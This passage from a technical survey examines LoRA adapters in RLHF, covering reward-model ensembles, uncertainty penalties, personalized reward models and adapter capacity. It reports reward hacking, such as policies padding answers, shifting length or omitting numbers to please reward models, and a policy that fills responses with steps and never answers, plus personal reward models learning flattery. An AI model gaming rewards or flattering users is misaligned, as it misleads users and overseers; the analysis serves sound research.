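The mean ranks A higher, while both cautious rules rank B higher because the models give it similar scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), an early study of the idea, tested the worst-case rule and a penalty based on the variance of the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between rules. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the worst-case rule generally did less well, though cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries.

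### The cost of five reward models

The table uses the earlier byte counts for a Llama model with 6.74 billion weights. The smaller adapters are the size used in the Llama2-7B experiment described below, where five adapters together have 1.25% as many weights as the model. The last column assumes that all five members train at once.

| Five reward models | Trained weights | Storage at 16 bits | Training memory before activations |
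|---|---|---|---|
| Five full models | 33.7 billion | 67.4 GB | 539 GB |
| One base, five rank-128 adapters | 1.6 billion | 16.7 GB | 39 GB |
| One base, five small adapters | 84 million | 13.6 GB | 14.8 GB |
| One frozen base, five linear heads | 20,480 | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB |

A linear head is a single output layer, so small that adding more heads barely changes the model's size. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that a Gemma-2B reward model takes up 9.34 GB on disk with either one head or ten.

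Adapters save memory here but little computation. Each adapter changes the base model's internal outputs, so five adapters need five passes over every response, while five heads can share one pass. The extra passes take less time than generating the response, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel.

### Linear heads and adapters compared

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of ensemble, each with three members, on AlpacaFarm. The policy and the reward models all started from AlpacaFarm's supervised Llama 7B model.

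- **Separate models.** Each member is a complete reward model, fully fine-tuned with its own random seed.
- **Linear-layer ensemble.** The members share one language model and have separate heads. Training updates the shared model and all the heads together.
- **LoRA-based ensemble.** Each member has its own adapter and head. Training first updates the shared model in full, with three heads, on AlpacaFarm's noisy simulated preferences. It then freezes that model and trains the adapters and heads on human preferences.

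The LoRA ensemble needed the full fine-tuning stage because adapters trained directly on the supervised model did not perform well. This requirement weakens the case for LoRA in two ways. The stage needs about 108 GB of memory, not counting activations, so LoRA saves memory only afterward. It also changes the base weights, so the reward models can no longer share a base with the policy the way they do in Hydra. Google's researchers trained accurate LoRA reward models without such a stage, so it may not always be necessary.

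Zhang and colleagues tested the ensembles with best-of-n sampling and with PPO. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They used n of 50, 100 and 200, and repeated these tests ten times and the PPO runs five times. Every kind of ensemble had a higher win rate than a single reward model. Ensembles of separate models and LoRA ensembles did best under best-of-n. The separate models did not fit in memory under PPO, where LoRA ensembles did better than ensembles of linear heads.

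The LoRA ensemble's lead over the linear-layer ensemble is uncertain. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, the LoRA ensemble's policy averaged 4.35 and the linear-layer ensemble's 4.20, with reported uncertainties of 0.12 and 0.10. (The results also list a score for separate models, although the researchers say they could not run PPO with them.) The second stage of the LoRA ensemble's training used only human preferences. The paper doesn't include a single reward model trained in the same two stages, so it's unclear how much of the LoRA ensemble's advantage came from that order.

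Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from its mean reward worked about as well as using the mean alone. They did not test using the lowest reward in the ensemble. In their experiments, the benefit therefore seems to have come from averaging out errors, with little further gain from penalizing disagreement between the models.

### Penalizing uncertain rewards

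Disagreement mattered more in the experiments of Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. They trained five adapters and gave the policy the reward

mean score − β₂ · (u − ū)

where u is the standard deviation of the five scores and ū is its average over earlier responses. A response on which the models disagree more than usual loses reward. The ordinary KL penalty remains, but its estimate can be negative, so Zhai and colleagues argue that a rare, poor response can escape it even when the reward model overrates that response.

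They tested the method on Reddit summaries, using a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and 350-million-parameter reward models, and on helpful dialogue, using Llama2-7B for both the policy and the reward models. A separate "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment. For the summaries, it also labeled the training preferences, much as in Gao and colleagues' study of overoptimization.

When the policy maximized the mean score alone, the gold reward eventually fell while the ensemble's score kept rising. Adding the uncertainty penalty prevented the fall and gave a higher gold reward, although the ensemble's score was lower. This comparison used four random seeds on the summaries. The final comparison with ordinary RLHF is harder to interpret because ordinary RLHF used a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, so the two methods differed in the number of reward models and how they were trained,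 as well as in the penalty.

The two studies may disagree about how useful a penalty is because their policies moved different distances from the starting policy. Best-of-n has a KL divergence from the starting policy of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 4.3 for n = 200. Zhai and colleagues saw overoptimized responses at divergences of roughly 50 to 100. Zhang and colleagues don't report how far their PPO policies moved.

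A penalty can also make a policy too conservative, because good responses can be unusual. Zhai and colleagues list the loss of high-quality outputs as a limitation.

### Whether adapters on one base differ enough

Zhai and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA ensembles did not measure uncertainty well. Disagreement among the members rose quickly as the policy began to change, but after that it barely distinguished good responses from overoptimized ones. The researchers suspected that the members were too similar, since they all share the same frozen weights and learn only a small change.

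To fix this, they added a training term that rewards differences between the adapters. They stack the members' A matrices into one tall matrix and train to raise the ratio of its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). If five rank-r matrices are identical and each has equal singular values, the ratio is √r. If all their rows are instead orthogonal and equally long, it is √(5r), or about 2.2 times as large. With this term, the members' disagreement rose more gradually as the policy moved.

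Random matrices with 4,096 columns are nearly unrelated to begin with. At rank 32, five of them already reach more than 99% of the maximum ratio, so the term can do little except keep them apart during training. The measure also ignores the B matrices, and two adapters with different A matrices can still give similar scores.

On Llama2-7B, reward-model accuracy was 68.5% for a single fully fine-tuned model, 71.0% for the ordinary LoRA ensemble and 72.0% for the diversified one. On the smaller model, the three accuracies differed by at most 0.3 points. The comparison did not include a single LoRA model, so the effect of using several adapters is unclear.

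The paper's calibration errors, which should measure the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, are all close to 0.5. That is implausibly large, since a model that gave every pair even odds and ranked 70% correctly would have an error of 0.2. The formula groups pairs by the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. If the researchers kept the sign of that difference, almost every group contained only pairs the model ranked correctly or only pairs it ranked incorrectly, which would produce errors near 0.5 for any model with modest confidence. The small differences in calibration error between methods therefore mean little.

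Training choices can affect how much ensemble members differ. Zhai and colleagues computed the preference loss from the members' average score. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) warns against this for LoRA ensembles, because all members then learn to correct the same error and their disagreement shrinks. *POETS* (2026), which trains ensembles of policies, reports that members differed more when the LoRA rank rose from 16 to 256 and when each member was trained with its own random weights on the examples.

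*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, including LoRA ensembles and separate heads. No method was consistently best. On general-purpose Qwen3 models, LoRA ensembles did better than methods that froze the base and trained only heads. The head-only methods did much better when the base had already been trained as a reward model, and the choice of base mattered more than most other decisions. The study measured accuracy and calibration on stored comparisons and did not train a policy.

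### Errors that every member shares

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between members. If each score has an error with variance s², and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the average of k scores has an error variance of

s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging five ensemble members cuts the typical error by 55% if their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 8% if the correlation is 0.8. Adding more members barely helps when the correlation is that high. The error that members share also does not affect the spread of their scores, so an uncertainty penalty based on that spread does not account for it.

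Eisenstein and colleagues found that a reward-model ensemble can help more when its members don't share a pretrained model. On Reddit summaries, they used best-of-n to choose responses and a larger reward model to compare them with the original policy's responses. The chosen responses won 85.3% of the time with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% with five fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and 90% with five that had different pretraining seeds. They fine-tuned the models in full, but adapters on one base have the same limitation because they also share a pretrained model. Giving each of five adapters a different base would require storing five bases, which would cancel nearly all the storage savings.

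Some reward hacking persisted even when the ensemble members had been pretrained differently. With an ensemble trained on helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and they became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Every ensemble member rewarded these patterns, probably because they had all learned the same shortcuts from the same data.

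### One adapter structure for many people

Reward models can also differ because the people who label the data disagree, and a single reward model has to average over their preferences. Training a separate adapter for each person avoids this, but one person rarely provides enough comparisons to train an adapter well.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, a paper at the AISTATS conference, proposed sharing half of the adapter. Person i's version of a weight matrix W is

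W′ᵢ = W + (α/r) · B Aᵢ

where everyone shares B and each person has their own Aᵢ. Roughly, Aᵢ determines which features of an answer matter to that person, and B determines how those features can change the model's output. The data from all users train B, so each person's comparisons have less to determine alone.

For a square matrix and N people, sharing needs (N + 1)/(2N) times as many trained weights as separate adapters, which is 60% for five people and always more than half. This saves some storage, but the main purpose of sharing is to make better use of limited data.

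The paper also gives a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average shortfall in true reward, compared with a chosen target policy for each person, is at most a constant times

√( C/(N n ν) + (r k + log(N/δ))/n + (1/ν) · √(T/N) )

Here n is the number of comparisons per person and k is the number of columns in W. C measures the complexity of the whole set of reward models. ν is large when people's true preferences require similar changes to the model, and T measures the changes that r shared directions cannot express.

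The first term is the error from learning B from everyone's data, and the second is the error from learning each Aᵢ from one person's data. Both shrink as people supply more comparisons, but the last term does not, so reward models for people with unusual tastes can remain inaccurate however much data they provide. The bound for an individual adds a term for how poorly the shared directions fit that person.

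The proof assumes that the reward changes smoothly with the weights, that some setting of the weights reproduces each person's true preferences, and that training finds the best-fitting weights. It also assumes that the policy maximizes the worst-case reward consistent with the data. Even under these assumptions, the bound is far too loose to predict results at realistic sizes. At rank 32 and 4,096 columns, r k is 131,072 for one matrix, while each person in the experiment supplied 5,373 comparisons. The second term is then about 24, so the bound guarantees little unless the unspecified constant is very small.

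Liu and colleagues ran their experiment on labels from the five people who had labeled the most Reddit summaries. They put rank-32 adapters on two of the attention matrices in each layer and tested three training schedules. Two of the schedules first trained a common adapter on everyone's data.

| Base model | Best earlier method (%) | Best shared-adapter schedule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 66.13 | 66.93 |
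| Llama-3 8B | 73.25 | 74.65 |

These are accuracies on 6,190 held-out comparisons, so the leads amount to about 50 and 87 comparisons. Each accuracy has a sampling error of nearly 0.6 points, and the best schedule differed for each base model. The improvement is plausible but small. Sharing B worked better than sharing A for all five people, contrary to what earlier work on other tasks had suggested. The paper reports no results for policies trained on these rewards, so its guarantee about policies remains untested.

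### Learning from a few comparisons

The simplest way to build a personal reward model is to train one adapter per person, and *EXACT* (2026) includes a rank-16 reward model of this kind as a baseline. But most users will never label thousands of answers, and an adapter trained on little data can memorize a person's past choices without learning their taste.

Later methods reduce what must be learned for each person. *LoRe* (2025) represents each person's reward as a combination of a few shared reward functions. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) introduces Meta Reward Modeling, which also trains the starting point so that a few examples are enough to adapt it to a person. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) uses one LoRA adapter for everyone and adjusts it for each person with a short vector that a small encoder computes from their past interactions.

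Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the strongest results among these approaches in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. They first examined reward models that receive a person's past comparisons in the prompt. When they reversed every past choice to represent someone with the opposite taste, 86% of the models' initially correct predictions stayed the same.

Their own method, P-TTT, writes the choices into the weights. For each past comparison, it takes the model's internal vectors for the chosen and rejected answers, k⁺ and k⁻, and updates a weight matrix:

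W ← W + η · v · (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

The vector v points in a direction associated with high reward and is the same for everyone, and η sets the step size. The total change is one column times one row, however many comparisons are added, so it is a rank-1 adapter. As in Liu and colleagues' method, B is shared and A is personal, but the model computes A in a single forward pass, without the backward pass that training normally needs. The researchers fully fine-tune the underlying reward model beforehand, so only the personal part is low-rank.

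The table gives accuracies on Llama-3.2-1B, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | UF-P-2 (%) | UF-P-4 (%) | PersonalLLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 49.9 | 58.5 | 50.0 |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 51.9 | 60.1 | 56.0 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 70.7 | 62.3 | 57.4 |
| P-TTT | 74.5 | 64.6 | 62.5 |

P-TTT was also 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning for each user. But all three benchmarks use artificial users. Each UF-P user cares about particular aspects of quality, and each PersonalLLM user is a mixture of existing reward models. A shared reward model does no better than chance on two of the benchmarks, which leaves far more room for personalization than Liu and colleagues found among real labelers. Low-rank methods may also fit preferences built from a few components better than they fit real preferences.

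### Personal rewards and flattery

A personal reward model learns whatever a person tends to choose, including agreement with their opinions. Favoring agreement is already a problem for shared models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study of personal advice in which AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. A personal reward model can learn which claims someone wants to hear, in addition to the general preference for agreement that a shared model can learn.

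If a user prefers flattering answers, a reward model that favors them scores higher on that user's held-out choices, so held-out accuracy cannot reveal the problem. Most of the direct evidence on personalization comes from studies that put information about the user in the prompt. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored user profiles to more agreement in several models, though not in GPT 5.1. Training on a personal reward might have a stronger effect, because it changes the policy's objective.

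Using one reward model for everyone also has a drawback. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) points out that average preferences exclude minority views, which personal models could represent, but warns that personal models could also create echo chambers. It uses personal scores only to choose among responses from a shared language model, so personalization cannot produce an answer that the shared model would not have written. *SynthesizeMe!* (2025) recommends a separate check against fixed ethical guidelines.

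Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested for flattery. One could do so by adapting two reward models to users with opposite opinions, giving both models the same factual question, and checking whether each still scores the correct answer above an incorrect one.

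## LoRA Without Regret: how much capacity reinforcement learning needs

Researchers in the experiments so far used adapters from rank 1 to rank 256, mostly choosing a familiar number or the best of several they tried. *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, studied more systematically how large an adapter needs to be. In reinforcement learning, even rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning. Schulman and colleagues think this is because a reward gives a model so little information that a very small adapter can hold all of it.

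The rewards came from checking answers to mathematics problems, so this was RLVR, not RLHF. The same reasoning suggests preference data would also fit in a rank-1 adapter. But enough capacity doesn't guarantee that training will find a good policy, and it doesn't stop a policy from exploiting a learned reward.

### Reinforcement learning at rank 1

Thinking Machines varied the rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate at every setting, including full fine-tuning. This avoids one of the main doubts about Google's comparison, where poor tuning could explain some of the largest gaps.

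The first reinforcement learning experiments trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The lab chose Llama because Qwen's developers had used pretraining data that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. As in GRPO, there was no critic, and each solution's reward was compared with the average for its group. Training maximized the sum over tokens of

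(p_learner / p_sampler) · advantage

where the ratio corrects for differences between the probabilities of the model that learns and those of the copy that generates the text.

On both datasets, LoRA matched the peak reward of full fine-tuning, within the noise, and worked over a wider range of learning rates. A larger experiment trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, which has about 103,000 generally harder problems, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. With the best learning rate for each setting, models trained with LoRA at every rank tested improved at almost the same pace as those trained with full fine-tuning. They also scored similarly on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and both methods led the model to write longer solutions in which it checked its work and backtracked.

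The lab's curves show no visible gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning across two models and three datasets after careful tuning. This is stronger evidence than the earlier comparisons offer, but it isn't a formal test of equality because the lab doesn't describe repeated runs or an equivalence margin.

### Counting the bits in a reward

A model that learns to imitate a text gets roughly one bit of information from each token. In reinforcement learning, a response of several thousand tokens may earn only one reward at the end, and that reward supplies at most one bit if it records only whether the answer is right.

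The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 solutions each, or 320,000 episodes, so its rewards could supply at most about 320,000 bits. Thinking Machines gives the size of a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B as 3 million weights. The author's count is 2.75 million, with 2.62 million for the model's 32 layers and 0.13 million for the output layer. Earlier research found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, the adapter could hold about 5.5 million bits, about 17 times as much as the rewards could supply.

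The post also derives the limit more formally. For one response, the REINFORCE update is

G = S · Adv

where S is the gradient of the response's log-probability and Adv is its advantage. Let R be the reward function, which the policy doesn't know. Given the training so far, the policy's choice of response reveals nothing new about R, so any new information has to come through the advantage:

I(G; R) ≤ I(S, Adv; R) = I(Adv; R | S) ≤ H(Adv)

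Here I is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity contains about another, and H is entropy, the average information in a quantity. Every term is conditional on the training history. The first inequality holds because computing G from S and Adv cannot create information. The equality holds because S alone contains no information about R, and the last step holds because the information the advantage provides can't exceed its entropy. If the advantage can take B distinct values, its entropy is at most log₂ B bits.

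One bit per solution is often an overestimate. A right-or-wrong reward carries a full bit only when the policy is right half the time. At a success rate of 10% or 90% it carries 0.47 bits, and at 1% it carries 0.08. A policy that always fails gets no information. Subtracting the group's average reward lets the advantage take more than two values, but all 32 advantages in a group depend on the same 32 rewards, so the group still supplies at most 32 bits.

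Thinking Machines applied the same count to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Its training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million episodes. The lab predicted that LoRA could reproduce the result, but didn't report trying it in its post.

### How much an adapter can store

The figure of 2 bits per weight came from training whole models on artificial facts. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured the capacity of adapters by training them to memorize sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each sequence contains 704 bits and has no pattern to learn, so any drop in the bits needed to encode it shows how much the adapter has stored.

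On a model with 2.2 million weights, LoRA stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, and full fine-tuning stored 3.95. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained weight, and that figure was still rising when training stopped. Two bits per trained weight is therefore a reasonable estimate of LoRA's capacity, even at rank 1.

Tan and colleagues also measured how much of this capacity is used during training. They taught three-digit addition to a 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model with a rank-4 adapter, using either supervised learning or GRPO. Both methods reached about 94% accuracy. Supervised learning stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and GRPO stored about 57. The adapter had 2.2 million weights, so both methods used a tiny fraction of its capacity for individual examples.

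In another test, they hid two-digit codes in the training data. Under GRPO, the model could get a code right only by guessing it. Supervised learning stored 92% of the information in the codes, while GRPO stored none. For a code that appeared 64 times in the data, GRPO sampled 1,536 answers, and at most 10 were right.

The one-bit limit applies only to the information in a reward. If a policy already gives the right answer often, each reward reinforces the whole text of that answer. This is probably why GRPO stored some of the additions but none of the codes.

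### What the bit count leaves out

An adapter with enough storage can still be unable to express the change a task needs, or training may fail to find that change. Tan and colleagues trained for 16,000 to 256,000 steps to approach an adapter's capacity, while many reinforcement learning runs last only a few hundred. The bit count also does not measure how many examples or how much computation a small adapter needs to match full fine-tuning.

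Adding capacity can even make training fail. *Structure Over Scale* reports GRPO on the same Qwen3-8B base model, using 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems:

| LoRA rank | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3 |
| 8 | 78.1 |
| 32 | 77.3 |
| 64 | 73.1 |
| 128 | 4.7 |
| 256 | 2.3 |

Full fine-tuning reached 77.3% with the same random seed and averaged 73.2% over three seeds. The low-rank results therefore agree with those of Thinking Machines, but the collapse at high ranks does not. The most likely reason is that *Structure Over Scale* used the same learning rate for every rank. Its researchers acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could change where the collapse begins. Keeping the learning rate constant during training worked for Thinking Machines but made every method collapse in *Structure Over Scale*, so even its low-rank runs may have been close to instability.

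Both experiments found rank 1 sufficient, although the comparison of twelve adapter methods in the next section did not.

### Which layers to adapt

Hu and colleagues originally put adapters only on the attention matrices, and many other papers, including AlpacaFarm and PE-RLHF, did the same. Thinking Machines found that this made LoRA perform worse. On Llama-3.1-8B, attention adapters of rank 256 performed worse than feed-forward adapters of rank 128, although both had about 0.25 billion weights. Once the feed-forward layers had adapters, adding them to the attention layers too did not help. The lab saw the same pattern in a mixture-of-experts model and in reinforcement learning on MATH.

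"LoRA Without Regret" offers a possible explanation. Early in fine-tuning, how much learning from one example changes the model's response to another depends on how similar their gradients are. The layers with the most weights contribute most to that similarity. In Llama-3.1-8B, the feed-forward matrices hold 81% of the weights in each layer's matrices, so adapters that leave them out train differently from full fine-tuning from the start.

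Feed-forward adapters also store more bits per weight than attention adapters. On the smallest model that Tan and colleagues tested, feed-forward adapters stored 3.06 bits per weight and attention adapters stored 2.03. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, feed-forward adapters stored more than four times as many bits per weight, though the attention adapters on that model were sensitive to the learning rate.

Given these results, the two earlier direct comparisons in RLHF may have understated what LoRA can do. The results are also evidence against judging adapters by rank or size alone. For mixture-of-experts models, Thinking Machines gave each expert its own adapter and divided the rank by the number of experts that process each token (eight in the Qwen3 model it used). This kept the ratio of adapter weights to base weights the same as in other layers.

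### Why LoRA needs a higher learning rate

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines checked the ratio with supervised training on 14 Llama and Qwen models. The best-fit ratio was 9.8, and it did not depend on model width.

For runs of fewer than about 100 steps, preliminary evidence suggested a ratio of 15. Matrix B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect at first, and training speeds up as B grows. A short run spends more of its time in this slow phase, so it benefits from a higher learning rate.

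The best learning rate hardly depends on the rank r, provided the adapter's output is divided by r. The product B A is a sum of r parts, each made from one column of B and one row of A. The first update changes each part by the same amount on average, so dividing the sum by r makes its average change the same at any rank. Between ranks 4 and 512, the best learning rate changed by a factor of less than two.

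The lab has no theory that explains the factor of ten. Its attempted derivation gives a factor of the model's width divided by 2α, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and the lab's α of 32.

In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) show that the ratio of the best LoRA learning rate to the best full fine-tuning rate depends on how the adapter is initialized and how its output is scaled. They analyzed a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. In the usual setup, where A starts random, B starts at zero and the output is divided by the rank, the best LoRA rate falls with the square root of the model's width, while the best full fine-tuning rate falls with the width itself. The ratio should therefore grow in wider models, but Thinking Machines did not find this across its 14 models.

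If B starts random, A starts at zero and the output isn't divided by the rank, then in theory the best learning rate depends on width in the same way for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Chen, Villar and Hayou tested this setup with GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B and GSM8K. The best learning rate was about the same at every rank and matched the best rate for full fine-tuning. A developer could therefore find the rate with less compute using LoRA, then reuse it for full fine-tuning. The tenfold difference in learning rate seems to come from the usual LoRA setup, not from low-rank training in general.

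Using the same learning rate for every rank can also create a false effect of rank. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes supervised experiments in which a model picks up a trait, such as a preference for cats, from another model's output. With a shared learning rate, models trained at medium ranks picked up the trait most strongly. When the learning rate was tuned separately for each rank, the trait was strongest at the lowest ranks and weakened steadily as rank rose.

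### Large batches and large datasets

In a supervised test on 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found that LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew. Raising the rank didn't help, so the lab suspects that the product of two matrices is harder to optimize than a single full matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so the gap matters less in practice.

Other supervised experiments also found that large batches hurt LoRA:

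- He and colleagues saw accuracy on GSM8K fall from 72.7% to 65.3% at a batch size of 256. They attribute the drop to the smaller number of updates that the same data then provide.
- *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports a decline at batch sizes of 256 and above even after tuning the learning rate.
- Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, found that very small batches are not always best either. The best size depended on the amount of training data but hardly on the rank or the size of the model.

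None of these results includes full fine-tuning, so they don't show that large batches hurt LoRA more.

The number of updates also matters in reinforcement learning. When the batch size in *Structure Over Scale* rose from 64 to 256, the same data provided 168 updates instead of 674, and accuracy at rank 8 fell from 78.1% to 20.3%. The rank-8 model was still improving steadily when training ended, so it probably needed more steps. The rank-64 model hardly learned, and its accuracy fell to 6.0%.

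A supervised dataset can also contain more information than an adapter can hold. In the Thinking Machines experiments, small adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning at first and then more slowly, and the slowdown came sooner at lower ranks. Their loss kept falling, but each further improvement took more training.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* suggests a rough rule for supervised learning: use at least as many adapter weights as there are tokens for the model to imitate. If each token carries about one bit of information and each weight can store about two, an adapter that follows this rule has at least about twice the capacity it needs. A rank-32 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 88 million weights. If InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations averaged 300 tokens, they would total about 4 million tokens, few enough for a rank-2 adapter. The supervised first stage of RLHF can therefore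 fit within a small adapter's capacity, though much larger instruction datasets could exceed it.

### Replications and a test with denser rewards

Two small replications support the rank-1 result. In one, Hugging Face trained the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 on mathematics problems for 500 steps, using rank-1 LoRA with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and full fine-tuning with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The two reward curves matched. The experiment is an example in a software guide, which includes no repeated runs and reports reward on the training problems rather than accuracy on new ones.

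mlsquare's code project *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* describes training a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model with GRPO for 50 steps, with a search over learning rates for each method. LoRA at ranks 1, 16 and 256 matched full fine-tuning. Each step used 256 responses, so a large batch did not visibly hurt LoRA in this short run. According to Hugging Face's guide, Thinking Machines recommends keeping batches below 32, but its original post sets no such limit.

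*RL Learning with LoRA*, a post by the developer kalomaze, reports less uniform results from tests with prime-rl, an open-source reinforcement learning library. On a name-sorting task, rank 1 was enough for a 4-billion-weight Qwen model to become competent, though full fine-tuning did slightly better. When the model had to put shuffled sentences back in order, ranks 1 and 4 lagged behind ranks 16 and 64 over 100 steps. The differences between ranks were larger still on mathematics with a 7-billion-weight model.

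Those differences may come from the learning rate. kalomaze divided the adapter's output by the square root of the rank and apparently used the same learning rate throughout. With that scaling, Chen, Villar and Hayou's analysis implies that the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the rank, so rank 1 would need 2.8 times the rate of rank 64. The low-rank runs may therefore have learned too slowly. On the sentence task, their rewards were still rising, and kalomaze suspects that these runs might have caught up with more training.

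A Stanford student project tested the information argument by changing how often the model received a reward. If capacity is what matters, more frequent rewards should require a higher rank. Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, trained a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model on MATH with three kinds of reward:

- **Outcome:** one reward for a correct final answer.
- **Process:** a reward for each reasoning step, from a model trained to judge whether steps are on the right track.
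- **Distillation:** a reward for each token, which depends on how likely a larger model finds that token.

The table shows accuracy on 100 held-out problems, averaged over three seeds. Before training, the model scored 37.5%.

| Reward | Rank 1 (%) | Rank 4 (%) | Rank 256 (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 55.0 | 46.7 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| Process, at its peak | 46.7 | 50.0 | 51.0 | 48.3 |
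| Distillation | 42.7 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 42.0 |

The accuracy of rank-1 LoRA was close to that of full fine-tuning with every reward, and more frequent rewards did not require a higher rank. The paper's claim that every LoRA result lies within one standard deviation of full fine-tuning is wrong for rank 4 with outcome rewards. With only 100 problems, each accuracy has a sampling error of about five points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

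Gernitis concludes that these results disprove the capacity argument, but the runs were too short to test it. Each run had 100 steps of 16 responses, with up to 1,536 tokens per response, for a total of at most about 2.5 million tokens. By Gernitis's count, a rank-1 adapter for this model has 1.1 million weights and can hold about 2.2 million bits. Even if distillation supplied a full bit per token, it would barely have filled this adapter, the smallest tested. Testing the argument would require a much longer run or an adapter far smaller than the rank-1 adapter.

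### From checked answers to human preferences

In reward-model training, a person's choice between two responses supplies at most one bit of information, however long the responses are. The training may therefore not need a large adapter, even though it is supervised learning. Each label in DPO also supplies at most one bit.

The estimates below are the author's own and use figures given earlier for the Reddit data and InstructGPT. A ranking of nine answers contains at most log₂ 9!, or 18.5 bits, because there are 9! possible orders. This is less than one bit for each of the 36 pairs, because the order of most pairs follows from the others. A ranking of four answers contains at most 4.6 bits.

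| Preference data | Human judgments | Maximum information in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Reddit summaries | 92,000 comparisons | 92,000 bits |
| Anthropic's HHH dialogues | About 161,000 comparisons | 161,000 bits |
| InstructGPT | 33,000 rankings of four to nine answers | 150,000 to 610,000 bits |

A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B can hold about 5.5 million bits, nine times the highest of these estimates. This fits Google's finding that rank 1 was the best LoRA setting for two of its six reward models.

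The useful information is smaller still because people's choices are noisy. If each InstructGPT labeler independently made the "right" choice with the same probability, their 72.6% agreement would imply a probability of about 84%, and each choice would provide only 0.36 bits of information about the right answer. But noise doesn't reduce the capacity needed to memorize every label, so a reward model with spare capacity can still overfit.

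The size of the HHH dataset comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Full RLHF Pipeline*, a tutorial that trains a preference model for about 630 steps, with 256 comparisons per step. The model's loss on new comparisons falls to about 0.55 nats (0.79 bits), compared with 1 bit for random guessing, so its predictions account for about a fifth of the information in new human choices.

A learned reward can take many values, so it may supply more than one bit per response. LLaVA-RLHF's reinforcement learning stage ran for 500 steps of 512 responses each. If every score were a 16-bit number and every bit carried new information, the run would supply 4.1 million bits. A rank-1 version of its adapter would have 3.9 million weights and could hold 7.8 million bits, so capacity would not be the obstacle even under these generous assumptions.

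None of the reinforcement learning experiments in this section trained a critic, so they don't show whether a small adapter would be enough for one.

A more serious problem is that the extra bits can describe the reward model's errors. The preference labels limit only how much a policy can learn from them about what people want. A small adapter is unlikely to prevent reward hacking, because a habit such as writing longer answers takes very little information to learn.

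The process reward in Gernitis's experiment was a learned model, and the policy exploited it at every rank and under full fine-tuning. Accuracy peaked between training steps 20 and 40 and fell to zero by step 80. The reward model scored each reasoning step without access to the correct answer, so the policy could get a higher reward by adding plausible steps. Eventually it filled the response with them and never gave an answer. This happened partly because of how the software split the text into steps and added up their rewards, so a differently designed process reward might not have failed.

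Thinking Machines Lab's closest example to classic RLHF is a tutorial that uses rank-64 adapters in all three stages on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The policy writes four responses to each prompt, and the preference model compares every pair in both orders. A response's reward depends on the share of comparisons it wins. The policy's win rate rises from about 45% to 93% in 60 steps and levels off around 98% after about 200.

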